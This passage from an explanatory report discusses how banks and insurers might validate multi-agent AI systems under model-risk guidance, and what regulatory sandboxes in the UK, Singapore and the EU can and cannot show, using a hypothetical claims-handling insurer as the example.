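One difficulty is how long validation takes. PwC says a financial institution typically takes one to three months to validate a risk model. At that pace, validating all four agents at once and then the whole system would take two to six months, and the supplier might replace the underlying model before the validators finished. PwC accepts that multi-agent systems may not need the same timelines, but does not say how much shorter they could safely be.

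The definition of a model is a deeper problem. Under the 2011 guidance, a model had to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The assessment agent's repair cost might count as one, but the coverage agent's reading of a policy does not estimate a quantity. PwC avoids this problem by describing a model more loosely as a system that transforms inputs into outputs, which would include almost any software.

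The 2026 guidance is narrower, applying only to "complex" quantitative methods and excluding software that follows fixed rules without any statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. If the insurer replaced its payment agent with an ordinary program, the guidance would not cover that program, even though it would move all the money.

In its November framework, OCC (2026) bases risk on consequences instead. Its example is a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which could be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. This is a good reason not to extend the old definition unchanged, since a bank that used it to decide what to test could examine a harmless writing assistant closely and overlook the software that sends payments.

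Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) that examiners already have some of the tools they need. He wrote this in September, before the OCC published its framework. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, reports that regulators consider definitive guidance impractical while the technology changes so fast, but argues that banks must face the risks anyway.

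Until regulators address agentic AI, each bank has to decide for itself how much testing is enough. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article in American Banker, criticizes the April guidance for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI alone. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that a group of attorneys general wants Congress to step in and take the opposite approach from the agencies, which left agents out of their guidance.

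The OCC's framework treats some model-risk principles as useful for agents, but lets banks adapt how often they validate a system and how independent the validators must be. Reasons for adapting include how fast the system changes, whether it gives different results from the same input, and how much it depends on a supplier's model. The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category, so a wrong payment remains an operational risk whether an agent or a clerk makes it.

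Much of the older practice applies to agents, which need independent checks, a register of versions and monitoring after launch at least as much as credit models do. The definition of a model and the usual pace of validation suit agents poorly. Both sides argue from the wording of the rules and the nature of the technology rather than from failure rates at banks that tried different approaches, so it remains unclear which approach would prevent more harm.

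### What a regulatory sandbox offers

Firms that join a regulatory sandbox can get advice from the authority that supervises them. Some programmes also provide data or computing power, and a few offer limited legal relief. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which hosted the test of City Developments' chatbot, gives organisations access to specialist testers.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs separate programmes for different stages of AI development. Its Supercharged Sandbox is for firms that are still experimenting with AI. AI Live Testing is for firms with a mature prototype they intend to launch soon, according to the FCA's *AI Live Testing now open for applications* (2026). These firms test their systems in real conditions under the FCA's oversight. The FCA and its technical partner, Advai, help them with questions about governance, risk management and monitoring.

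Live Testing is still small. Financial Planning Today's *FCA selects more firms for AI Live Testing* names seven firms that joined in October 2025, including NatWest, Monzo and the home insurance company Homeprotect. The second group has eight, including Barclays, Experian and UBS. Some of its projects use agentic AI, but the published descriptions do not show how many involve several agents working together.

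Applications to the FCA's original Regulatory Sandbox and its Innovation Pathways advice service rose by 49% in a year (FCA, 2026). The increase reflects growing demand for support but doesn't measure whether firms' products are safer. According to The Paypers' *FCA selects second cohort for AI Live Testing programme* (2026), the second group is expected to finish testing by the end of 2026, with an evaluation to follow in early 2027. The FCA has also promised to report on good and poor practice in late 2026.

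EU law provides for regulatory sandboxes. FEDIL gives 2 August 2027 as the new deadline for national AI sandboxes, and CADE Project reports that the Omnibus adds an EU-level sandbox. Under the AI Act, the authority running a sandbox guides the firm through an agreed plan and writes a report at the end, which the firm can use as evidence that it complies with the Act. If the firm follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it will not be fined for breaching the Act during the test, but it must still compensate anyone the test harms.

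The Act also allows firms to test some high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. Firms need an approved plan and, in most cases, the informed consent of the people taking part. The test can last up to six months, with one possible extension, and the firm must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. An agent that recommends whether to grant a loan could meet that last condition if a person made the final decision. The condition would be harder to meet for an agent that sends money immediately, because the bank may not be able to recover the money.

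### What admission does not prove

Regulators admit firms to a sandbox before testing, so admission doesn't show that a system passed the tests. Admission also doesn't mean the regulator has approved the product, and the firm's ordinary legal duties still apply. In the UK, for example, named senior managers remain accountable for their part of the business, whether people or AI agents do the work.

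Suppose the insurer joins a live-testing programme and its agents handle 150 real claims without a wrong payment. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 2%, which would mean 40 wrong payments a week at full volume. The regulator's involvement does not lower that bound. Its staff may notice that the refusal letters are unclear or that nobody has the authority to stop the agents at weekends, but they are unlikely to find a fault that occurs in one claim in 1,000.

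Even if firms in these programmes had fewer failures after launch, the programmes might not be the reason. The FCA looks for firms with mature prototypes, and firms that volunteer for supervision may already be more careful than their competitors. It would be fairer to compare participants with similar firms that applied but did not get a place.

The insurer should finish its technical sandbox tests before it applies. It could then show the regulator its hazard log and the traces from failed tests, and ask about what those tests cannot settle, such as how clearly a refusal letter must explain the agents' decision.
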